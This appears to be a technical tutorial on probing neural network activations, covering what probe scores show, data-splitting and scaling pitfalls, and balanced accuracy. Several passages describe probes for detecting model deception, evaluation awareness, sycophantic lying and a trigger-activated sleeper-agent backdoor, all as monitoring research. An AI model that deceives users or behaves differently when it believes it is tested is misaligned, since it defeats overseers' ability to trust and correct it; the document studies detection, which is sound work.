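# Probe accuracy as evidence of representation: balanced accuracy, chance normalisation and nonlinear probes

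## What a probe is and what its score is meant to show

A probe is a small classifier (or a regressor, if the property is a quantity) trained to predict some property from a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe does well on examples outside its training data, people often cite its score as evidence that the network represents the property. This is sometimes justified, but often the score supports only a weaker claim, and finding out which takes a good deal of extra measurement.

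A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then computes one vector of numbers per token. Activations are the numbers at one layer for one input or one token. Training a probe therefore requires choosing a layer and a token position. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the vector for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The dogs near the gate are asleep", the vector at "gate" can contain information about whether the subject is plural, but the vector at "The" cannot, because "dogs" comes after it.

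Suppose that is the property of interest. The researcher collects sentences, labels each subject singular or plural, runs the sentences through the network and saves one activation vector h for each. The probe then computes

p(plural) = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b and nothing else. This is a linear probe, since it predicts from a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe, usually a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), puts one or more layers of its own in between and can pick up combinations that no weighted sum captures.

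Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, built this task with 100,000 training sentences, an even split between singular and plural, and no subject noun shared between training and test. Guessing scores 50%. A classifier given only sentence length scored 50.3%, but one given only weighted word counts, with no neural network, scored 68.9%. Word counts help because the subject's grammatical number was also the majority number in 75.9% of the test sentences. A probe that scores 80% on this task is therefore 30 points above guessing but only about 11 points above word counts.

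### Where the method came from

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image-recognition networks and called these classifiers "probes". They compared probes to thermometers, which measure a system at many points without disturbing it. On ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the network's layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% even before training, when the weights were still random.

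Language researchers had started slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors for single words), followed in 2016 by work on translation systems and on vectors for whole sentences. Researchers used these classifiers because they could not tell what the vectors contained. Belinkov also notes that people interpreted the results loosely. They took a good score to show the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of the information, often without defining these terms, and a bad score to show that the information was missing. The second inference is unsafe, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is there.

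### Truth, deception and being tested

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 applies probes to properties of language models that matter for safety. These papers tend to report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Deception probes can score very high. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on strategic deception outside the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes growing interest in using such probes as automatic metrics for deceptive text, and attributes their failures on unfamiliar writing styles to narrow training data.

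A high score can also leave it unclear which property the probe has found. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the example of a probe trained only on contexts where the model should answer truthfully. The true answer and the answer that the task prescribes are then the same in every training example, so the data fit a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" equally well. Only contexts that call for a false answer can distinguish the two.

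Several groups have used probes to check whether a model distinguishes a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes passed 0.7 AUROC at the best layer of every model, and concludes that the models represent the difference. The best of ten probes in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did worse, with a median of 0.661 over four benchmarks and a confidence interval that included chance on two of them.

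### Three claims

Authors cite scores like these in support of three claims that are easy to run together.

The weakest claim a probe score can support is that the property is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can recover it from the activations, on held-out data, better than the floor. The floor is the score of the best predictor that sees no activations but may know how common each label is, or where the token is in the text. Showing decodability requires a held-out score (preferably balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally), a floor to compare it with, and some assurance that neither luck nor memorising explains the gap. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, included comparisons with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random probes that had the same statistics as the trained ones.

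Decodability is enough for some jobs, such as monitoring, where a probe has to raise an alarm but doesn't have to show how the model works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a linear probe for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The probe picked out triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

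A stronger claim is that the property is easier to decode from the trained network's activations than from the raw input or an untrained network's activations. Supporting it requires training the same kind of probe on each and finding that the one on the trained network scores clearly higher. As a variant of this comparison, *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much the activations contribute beyond a baseline that the probe already has.

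The claim that the network uses the property is causal. If it is true, changing the property's encoding in the activations should change the network's output as predicted. For example, if someone edits the activations for "The dogs near the gate" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is". A probe score cannot replace that intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

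*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a distinction could be decoded from models' activations, but not that the models used it. Linear probes separated test contexts from deployment contexts in 35 models, with AUROCs of up to 0.86. But when the researchers added the corresponding direction to the activations at a single layer in three models, the behavioural measure moved by at most 0.017. The models may still use the distinction, because the edit touched only one direction at one layer and a network may carry the same information elsewhere.

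The claims also don't form a sequence in which each includes the one before. A language model clearly uses the identity of the word it has just processed, but the network didn't make that identity easier to decode, because it was already easy to decode from the input. Conversely, a layer may make a property easier to decode as a by-product, without any later layer using it.

### Why "the information is there" is often trivial

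There is a formal reason for keeping decodability apart from what the network added. Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. The data processing inequality concerns chains in which each step depends only on the one before. Here the chain runs from a property P to an input S to the activations R that the network computes from S, and the inequality states that

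I(P;R) ≤ I(P;S)

No layer holds more information about a property than the input does. Whether a subject is singular or plural is at most one bit of information, and exactly one bit when both are equally common. If the sentence determines which it is, all of that information is present before the network processes the sentence.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved the stronger result that the two quantities are equal for BERT, a language model that many probing studies used, as long as it never gives two different sentences the same vectors. This is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, and it means that an ideal decoder could recover the sentence from its vectors. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights that keeps its inputs distinct.

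This holds even for properties that seem to call for knowledge. A sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" has a fixed truth value, so a decoder with no limits could be an enormous lookup table from sentences to truth values. It would score perfectly on the text, and perfectly on the activations of any network that keeps sentences apart. (One token's vector at one layer may well hold less than the full sentence. The inequality sets a maximum.)

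So the interesting quantity is how accessible the information is. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion printed next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognise the lion only in the picture. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain plenty of information about an enemy's plans that nobody can extract. It proposes measuring information relative to a family V of permitted decoders. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, for example, the data processing inequality need not hold, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that learned activations can have more usable information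 than the input they came from. The definition of "decodable" therefore has to name the kind of probe.

Pimentel and colleagues' measurements support this, somewhat against the spirit of their theorem. They estimated how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remains given BERT's vector for the word in context, and how much remains given a fastText embedding, which ignores context. For each estimate they trained 50 deep MLP probes and kept the best. In theory BERT's vector cannot leave more uncertainty than fastText's, because it determines the word. Yet BERT left less uncertainty in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque it left 0.36 bits while fastText left 0.29. Since the theory rules out the Basque result, the probes must have failed to extract information that was there, so even these strong probes were measuring ease of extraction. Pimentel and colleagues themselves urged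 the field to define that notion properly.

The same inequality applies between the last layer and the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies a task in which a model gets a list of pairs and must recall the partner of one item. On trials where gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a probe still decoded the right partner 73% of the time. A model can make such errors without losing any information between its last layer and its output, as a simple counterexample in the paper shows. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, let the last layer hold Z exactly, and let the model's scores for the two answers be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. When Z is 1, the model is wrong and the probe is right, but the scores still determine Z completely.

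### When decodable information counts as a representation

Saying that activations represent a property claims more than saying they carry information about it, and philosophers have tried to specify the difference. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the activations bear information about the property (Information), the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation). Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

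A probe score can show only that the first condition, Information, is met. Harding counts Information as satisfied when some probe's average error on unseen data falls below a threshold. Given the data processing argument, this is easy to meet, since an unrestricted probe could pass on almost any network. Harding restricts the probes for the Use condition, counting only those that could plausibly stand in for the network's own later layers, such as linear probes. The test for Use is to remove everything these probes could decode, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and check whether performance drops.

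The concept of misrepresentation is meant to explain a model's failures. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may do so because its activations encode the subject as plural. A probe that outputs "plural" for this sentence is consistent with that explanation, but the activations could also encode the subject correctly as singular and the probe could be wrong. Accuracy counts the probe's output as an error in both cases.

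Not everyone accepts the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general, and rejects the need for a misrepresentation condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a long tradition on which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. On that view, a probe is direct evidence of representation. But if carrying information were sufficient, a network with random weights would represent nearly everything about its input, which seems a good reason to require further conditions.

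For truth in particular, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's Information, and use to Harding's Use. Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together logically and stay the same when statements are rephrased. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subject matters.

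Their main evidence against relying on accuracy alone is a set of truth probes from 2023 that scored above 80% on common facts. The training sentences contained no negations, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Test sets for truth must also consist of settled, unambiguous facts, and on such sets truth coincides with other properties, like being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

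More probing can help test for coherence and uniformity, since this only requires new test sets with negated sentences and new domains. The evidence so far is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes carried over well between most kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, and the result is harder to interpret for belief than for grammar. Switching a subject from plural to singular should change the verb from "are" to "is". The effect of switching a belief from true to false is harder to predict because it depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help both a system that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, and the two will behave quite differently.

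## Training a probe

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code, and most mistakes happen in the steps around it, such as defining the label, saving the activations and splitting the data. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes these steps in enough detail to copy. Jiang trained several kinds of small network, including transformers (the design behind most language models) and Mamba (which carries a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens), each with four layers and 128 numbers per activation vector. Each network learned one of three tasks for which a short program can compute the right label at every input position.

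In the parity task the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the label at each position is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In permutation composition each symbol stands for swapping two of three objects or rotating all three, and the label is which of the six possible arrangements results from all the symbols so far. The order of the symbols matters. In the bracket-depth task the input is a string of brackets, and the label is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10.

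### Defining the label

A high score on bracket depth is not evidence that the network keeps track of which bracket has to close next. The strings "([" and "[(" both have depth 2, but a different bracket has to close next in each. Depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any activations that keep those two counts. Jiang tested separately for this tracking by probing for the type of the innermost open bracket. A probe at the third layer had a balanced accuracy of 0.961 on transformers trained to output that type and 0.543 on transformers trained to output depth, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

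A label can also coincide with something else in the data. Researchers who study whether models recognise tests often contrast benchmark questions with casual user messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes trained on this contrast easily reach almost 100% from format alone. To remedy this, it pools four kinds of prompt, so that the "test" and "deployment" labels each occur with both benchmark-style and casual wording.

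A label can describe the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, or the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Labels for behaviour have to come from running the model and recording what it does. If the researcher labels each request by whether the model *should* refuse it, the probe learns to predict that instead, and the two labels differ whenever the model makes a mistake.

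### Choosing a position and saving the activations

When each token has its own label, as in Jiang's tasks, every position is a training example. Jiang trains one probe per layer on examples from all positions. When the label applies to a whole prompt, researchers usually use the last token's vector, the only one that can contain information from the whole prompt.

The probe's position can change the result a great deal. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that reads a group conversation, writes out some reasoning and then decides whether to speak or stay silent. A probe for that decision had an AUROC of 0.664 just before the reasoning, no higher than 0.68 three quarters of the way through, and 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end may recover information from the text the model has just written. To support a claim about what the model had decided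 before it started reasoning, the probe has to be placed before the reasoning.

After choosing a layer, a researcher must still decide which activations to save. In most current language models, each layer, or block, adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Jiang saves this stream immediately after each block, but standard software doesn't always return it in that form. Mamba's code returns a block's output and the earlier stream separately, so saving only the stream gives activations from one block too early. The relative difference between these and the correct activations was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. For the Pythia models, the software returns the last layer's activations only after a final normalisation step, which rescales them.

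Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found the same normalisation in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the average size of the vectors fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, the final layer. The software gives no warning. The final layer is still usable for a probe, but its scale differs from that of the other layers.

Yen also reports an error in preparing the input. Many models expect a start token at the beginning of the input. The chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, already inserts one, and converting its output to tokens in the usual way adds another. With two start tokens, Yen's probe on Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.534, about the level of guessing. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the layer that Yen's procedure selected. Yen doesn't interpret the corrected score because it wasn't compared with random directions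 for that model. But the error alone could have led someone to conclude that Mistral's activations lacked the information. Printing the tokens of a few inputs before saving any activations would reveal the duplicate.

### Why training accuracy shows nothing

Let d be the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers one activation vector contains. A linear probe for two classes has d weights and one constant, so it has d + 1 numbers to adjust. Suppose there are d + 1 training examples with vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, and give each a target yᵢ of +1 or −1 according to its class. Fitting all of them exactly means solving

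w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ  for i = 1, …, d + 1

This is a system of d + 1 linear equations with d + 1 unknowns. It has a solution for every choice of targets if the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. The probe can then classify every training example correctly, even if the labels are random. The same is true with fewer examples.

In two dimensions the limit is three points. A straight line can separate any one corner of a triangle from the other two, but no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. In d dimensions, a linear probe cannot fit every two-class labelling of more than d + 1 points, but it can still fit exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points in general position.

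Probing studies are often well inside this limit. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's activations at one of nine sentences and trained a probe to tell which sentence they had altered. They had 288 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, so the probe could fit any labels. In one setting, its accuracy on held-out examples was 83.1% when trained on the true labels and 12.0% when trained on shuffled labels, where guessing gives 11.1%. A probe can therefore be useful even when training examples are scarce, but all of the evidence has to come from data it hasn't seen.

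### Splitting the data

Held-out data are a fair test only if they don't repeat the training data. Neighbouring positions in one of Jiang's sequences share almost all of their history, and their activations may be very similar. Jiang therefore assigns whole sequences to the training set (80%) or the test set (20%) before breaking them up into positions.

Yen shows how much the way data is split can affect a probe's measured accuracy. The study tested whether language models, when breaking a passage into separate claims, sometimes replace what the passage states with what they remember from training. Each question came with two versions of a passage, one that agreed with the usual answer and one where someone had swapped in a different answer. Yen trained a probe to detect whether the passage conflicted with the usual answer, using 852 activations. When Yen split these at random, the probe's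 held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equally common classes. When Yen kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split, accuracy at the same layer was 0.56.

To see how a score gets below chance, write the activations of the two versions as

conflict: m + δ  no conflict: m − δ

where m is what the two have in common (the question, the topic, most of the passage) and δ is half the difference between them. Suppose the conflict version is in the training data and its partner is in the test data. The probe's score for the training example is s = w · (m + δ) + b, and training pushes it above zero. The partner's score is s − 2w · δ. With many dimensions and few examples, the probe can get the training example right by using whatever is peculiar to m, such as the topic of that one question. Then w · δ is small, the partner's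 score also stays above zero, and the probe labels it "conflict". That is wrong, because the partner always has the opposite label.

If δ points in much the same direction for every question, the probe can learn that direction and get the partner right as well. The probe apparently had little shared direction to learn at layer 8, where accuracy under the clean split was only 0.56, compared with about 0.88 at the best layer. The damage from a bad split can therefore differ between layers, and Yen concludes that accuracy under such a split is no basis for choosing a layer.

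In a second case, from *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a probe had to predict from the activations for a single reply whether people had preferred it to an alternative. Its accuracy was 21.75%, and 74% of the test replies had their alternative in the training data. If the probe was guessing on the other 26%, it was right on only about 12% of the replies whose alternative was in the training data.

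Another probe in that study erred in the opposite direction, with a leak inflating its score to 84.5%. Its input was the difference Δ between the activations for the two replies, and the data contained each pair twice, as Δ with one label and as −Δ with the other. By design, reversing the probe's input reversed its output, so once it had fitted Δ in training, it was bound to be right about −Δ in the test. This kind of leak is more dangerous because people are less likely to investigate a good score than one below chance.

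The remedy in both cases is to split by the unit the rows came from, here the pair, and then check that no unit has rows on both sides of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) splits by question and includes this check in its code.

It isn't always obvious which unit to split the data by. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares ways of detecting false answers to questions about people. No question appeared twice, but some questions were about the same person. On one model, Mistral, an MLP probe scored 0.867 under a random split and another method scored 0.846. When each person's questions were kept on the same side of the split, the probe fell to 0.681 and the other method only to 0.824, so the random split had ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

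Smaller overlaps between training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes the vectors that a model stores for the items in its vocabulary, where "Dog" and "dog" are separate items. Keeping such variants on the same side of the split lowered the median balanced accuracy across word categories only from 0.874 to 0.841, but one category fell to 0.500, which is chance, so its above-chance accuracy had come entirely from the variants. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), some activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical. With copies on both sides of the split, AUROCs were close to 1 even in a control comparison designed to have no difference to detect. Searching for duplicate vectors takes little compute and is worth doing on any dataset.

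How strictly to separate training and test data depends on the claim. Rubin and colleagues kept all nine versions of a passage in the same split, but individual sentences could recur in other passages. They note that the scores therefore don't show whether the probe works on new sentences. For a further experiment, they drew the training and test sentences from separate pools.

### Standardising the activations

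The numbers in an activation vector can differ greatly in how much they vary. Standardising puts them on one scale by computing, for each dimension j,

zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ is the mean and σⱼ the standard deviation. One reason to do this is the penalty on large weights that most probes use. A dimension that varies little needs a large weight to affect the prediction, so without standardising the penalty would hold it back merely because of its scale. The other reason is practical. According to scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, part of the user guide to a popular Python library, the library's usual fitting algorithm performs worse on badly scaled data.

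The means and standard deviations must come from the training part alone, and the same values then apply to the test part. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* shows why with 200 examples that have 10,000 random features each and random labels. Using all the data to pick the 25 features that best match the labels, before splitting, gives a test accuracy of 0.76. Picking them from the training part alone gives 0.5, as expected with random labels. Standardising leaks much less than this because it doesn't use the labels, but even a small leak should be avoided because doing so takes no extra work.

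The means and standard deviations are part of the finished probe, along with its weights. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) saves them with each probe and reuses them when testing the probe on other datasets. Dividing each weight by σⱼ gives the probe's direction in terms of the original activations. If this step is skipped, removing the probe's direction from the network will remove the wrong one.

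### Fitting

For K classes, a linear probe has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class. It turns the standardised vector z into probabilities:

pₖ(z) = exp(wₖ · z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

With two classes this amounts to the formula with σ in the previous section. Training then looks for the weights and constants that make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ aᵧᵢ log pᵧᵢ(zᵢ) + (1 / 2Cn) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

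Here n is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct class of example i, and aᵧᵢ is the weight given to that class. The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct classes. The second is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the probe's weights.

Without the penalty, there may be no best solution. If the probe can classify every training example correctly, doubling all its weights and constants makes its predictions more confident and lowers the first term, and doubling them again lowers it further. The penalty prevents this endless growth and also tends to keep the probe from giving large weights to details that help with only one or two examples.

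The class weights matter when some classes are rare. The "balanced" option in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* sets

aₖ = n / (K nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of training examples in class k. In Mendi and Bent's full dataset, speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. Balanced weights for those two classes would be about 3.8 for speaking and 0.57 for silence, so that each class contributes half of the total weight. Without them, a probe can achieve a fairly low loss by leaning towards silence whenever the activations leave it in doubt.

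C sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller C means a heavier penalty. (From version 1.10, scikit-learn is replacing C with alpha, which equals 1/C.) Jiang uses C = 1, after trying other values on the hardest case, which had 64,000 training examples and 11 classes. Setting C = 1/n lowered the accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418.

The collapse occurs because the penalty is much larger with C = 1/n. In the formula, the factor in front of the squared weights is then 1/2, which is 64,000 times the 1/128,000 it is with C = 1 and n = 64,000. A probe with every weight at zero that gives all 11 classes equal probability has a loss of log 11, or about 2.4. With the larger factor, weights whose squares add up to 5 add a penalty of 2.5, which is more than the loss could fall even if the probe got every example right. A reader who saw only the 0.418 might conclude that the layer hardly encodes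 the property, even though the activations were the same in both cases.

The formula divides the penalty by n, so a given C also imposes a lighter penalty per example on a large dataset than on a small one. The same C can therefore impose penalties of different strength in different studies. Rubin and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiment, and Mendi and Bent used 0.1. The choice of C also affects whether the probe's direction is useful for intervening on the network later.

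The fitting algorithm approaches the solution in steps, and scikit-learn stops it after 100 by default, even if it hasn't converged. Jiang allows up to 10,000 steps and records how many each fit took. If the probe at any layer fails to converge, Jiang marks that combination of task and network as failed and reports no score for it. This is stricter than most practice, but it prevents a layer from looking worse than its neighbours just because the algorithm ran out of steps there.

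### Choosing settings and a layer

Comparing values of C requires data that the probe hasn't trained on, separate from the test data. If a researcher tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the highest test score, that score is partly due to luck. Researchers usually avoid this by setting aside part of the training data for validation. For one experiment, Rubin and colleagues had 360 training examples. They fitted probes on 270 of them with C at 0.1, 0.5 and 2, compared the results on the other 90, and refitted the probe on all 360 with the best value before testing.

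The validation split needs the same grouping as the test split. If near-copies with the same label appear in both the training and validation data, settings that let the probe memorise will do best on validation, so the procedure will tend to choose too light a penalty. *Learning to Read Out* therefore keeps variants of a word together in both splits.

The layer is also a setting, often the one with the most options. Mendi and Bent select it by cross-validation within the training data. They divide those data into several parts and use each in turn for validation, without using the test data. With three independently generated datasets, Rubin and colleagues could choose the layer on two, score the probe on the third, and rotate which dataset is held out.

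Choosing the layer with the highest score is arbitrary when several layers tie. On bracket depth, every kind of network Jiang trained reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so which one was chosen as "best" depended on the random seed. For the four-layer Mamba networks, two seeds picked the third layer and two picked the fourth. Removing the probe's direction reduced the network's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at the third layer and did not reduce it at the fourth. This difference comes entirely from the tie, but it looks like large variation between networks when the results are averaged over seeds.

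Jiang's rule selects the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. The rule always gives the same answer for the same scores, and it identifies the layer where the property first becomes about as readable as it ever gets. A researcher should fix the margin in advance and apply it to validation scores. Jiang's protocol describes only training and test parts, which does little harm when scores are at the ceiling or when one value of C beats another by 0.56. Closer comparisons require a third part for validation.

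Even a properly chosen layer may be best only for the data used to choose it. In Yen's study, held-out accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. Yen then applied the same probes to claims the model had extracted from biographies with an altered year. The task was to separate claims that restored the true year from those that copied the false one. On this task, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Yen found no reliable rule for picking the layer in advance and recommends reporting the scores for every layer.

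After fixing the layer, the position and C, the researcher scores the probe once on the test data. If the researcher changes the label or the settings in response to the result, those data have become validation data, and the next version of the probe needs a new test set.

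## Balanced accuracy and chance normalisation

The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose a test set has 950 negative examples and 50 positive ones, and a probe classifies 855 of the negatives and 40 of the positives correctly. Its accuracy is 0.895, lower than the 0.95 it would get by ignoring the activations and always answering "negative". Yet the probe does distinguish the classes, because it flags 80% of the positives and only 10% of the negatives.

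Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by scoring each class separately. The recall of class k is the share of its examples that the probe classifies correctly:

rₖ = (correctly classified examples of class k) / (all examples of class k)

Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the K classes:

BA = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ

Normalised balanced accuracy stretches the scale so that chance scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

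(BA − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

In the example, the probe's recalls are 0.90 and 0.80, and those of the constant answer are 1 and 0.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probe | 0.895 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

When all classes are the same size, balanced accuracy equals accuracy. Otherwise, according to scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, it equals accuracy with each example weighted by the inverse of its class's frequency. The "balanced" training option uses the same weights, so it pushes a probe towards high balanced accuracy, while unweighted training pushes it towards high plain accuracy.

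With more than two classes, a paper should state its formula, because scikit-learn lists different definitions of balanced accuracy. One of them averages recall and specificity for each class, where specificity is the share of examples from other classes that the probe correctly keeps out of that class. Under this definition, a probe that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 however many classes there are, because the class it names has recall 1 and specificity 0, and every other class has recall 0 and specificity 1. With four classes, normalising that score using 1/K as the chance level would give 0.33 instead of 0.

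### Why guessing scores 1/K

Take a guesser that answers "class k" with probability qₖ whatever the input is. On average it gets a share qₖ of the examples in class k right, so

E[rₖ] = qₖ for every class k

E[BA] = (1/K) Σₖ qₖ = 1/K

because the probabilities add up to 1. The class frequencies don't appear anywhere. They do appear in the guesser's expected accuracy, which is Σₖ πₖqₖ if πₖ is the frequency of class k, and which is highest when the guesser always names the most common class. (1/K is an average, and a random guesser can land well above it on a small test set.)

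Normalising makes scores comparable across tasks with different numbers of classes. A balanced accuracy of 0.70 on two classes gives (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, and 0.55 on four classes gives (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40.

To interpret the normalised score, suppose a probe is certain to be right on a share p of each class's examples and guesses on the rest. Its expected balanced accuracy is p + (1 − p)/K, which normalises to exactly p. A score of 0.40 is therefore as good as being certain to be right on 40% of examples and guessing on the rest. Real probes rarely work like that, since they may be slightly unsure about every example. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, interprets the two-class score as the probability of an informed prediction.

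Powers notes that some multiple-choice exams use the same correction. With four options, a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1. A student who answers a fraction a of the questions correctly averages 3a − (1 − a) = 4a − 1 marks per question. Dividing by the maximum of 3 gives (4a − 1)/3, which equals (a − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4).

The lowest possible score is −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two classes and −1/3 for four. A clearly negative score often indicates a fault in the procedure. Yen's probe, for example, had an accuracy of 0.244 on two equally common classes because of the split.

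### A case where the constant answer wins

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied language models that can call software tools. They trained linear probes to predict, from the activations at the last input token, whether the model's response would contain an unsafe tool call. To choose a layer, they compared balanced accuracies on up to 2,560 labelled responses per model. At the chosen layers, the results were as follows (the last column is computed from the one before it):

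| Model | Unsafe responses | Accuracy of constant answer | Probe accuracy | Probe balanced accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 2,560 | 99.92% | 93.83% | 96.91% | 0.94 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 318 of 2,559 | 87.57% | 83.21% | 85.29% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,715 of 2,541 | 67.49% | 73.39% | 73.66% | 0.47 |

The Llama probe is the best of the three and the Qwen probe the worst when they are ranked by their accuracy minus that of the constant answer. Balanced accuracy reverses the order. Balanced accuracy seems right for Ministral, because the probe's recalls average 85% and its accuracy is below the constant answer's only because unsafe responses are fairly rare there.

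The Qwen score is much less reliable. Only two responses were unsafe, both from the same group of related scenarios, so recall on that class could only be 0, 50% or 100%. The probe caught both, but if it had missed one, its balanced accuracy would have been about 72%. Bonás and colleagues warn that having so few unsafe responses makes the choice of layer for this model unreliable. Balanced accuracy is also undefined when a class is missing from the test data, which happened in 3,491 of the 10,000 random resamples they drew to estimate the uncertainty.

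### Youden's J and Cohen's kappa

With two classes, the normalised score simplifies to

r₊ + r₋ − 1

where r₊ is the recall on positives and r₋ the recall on negatives. This is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Since 1 − r₋ is the false-positive rate (the share of negatives that the probe flags), J is also the recall on positives minus the false-positive rate. In the example that is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

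Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a practical reason to care about J. They are concerned with "judges", which are classifiers that label the outputs of language models, but the algebra applies to probes too. If a share x of the examples is truly positive, the classifier flags a share

y = r₊x + (1 − r₋)(1 − x)

When x changes by Δx, the flagged share changes by JΔx. Suppose the example probe runs on two sets of prompts, one 10% positive and the other 20% positive. It flags 17% of the first set and 24% of the second. Both figures overestimate x, but they differ by 7 points, which is 0.70 times the true difference of 10 points. A researcher comparing how often a property occurs in two models should therefore want a high J, provided that the recalls are the same in both models.

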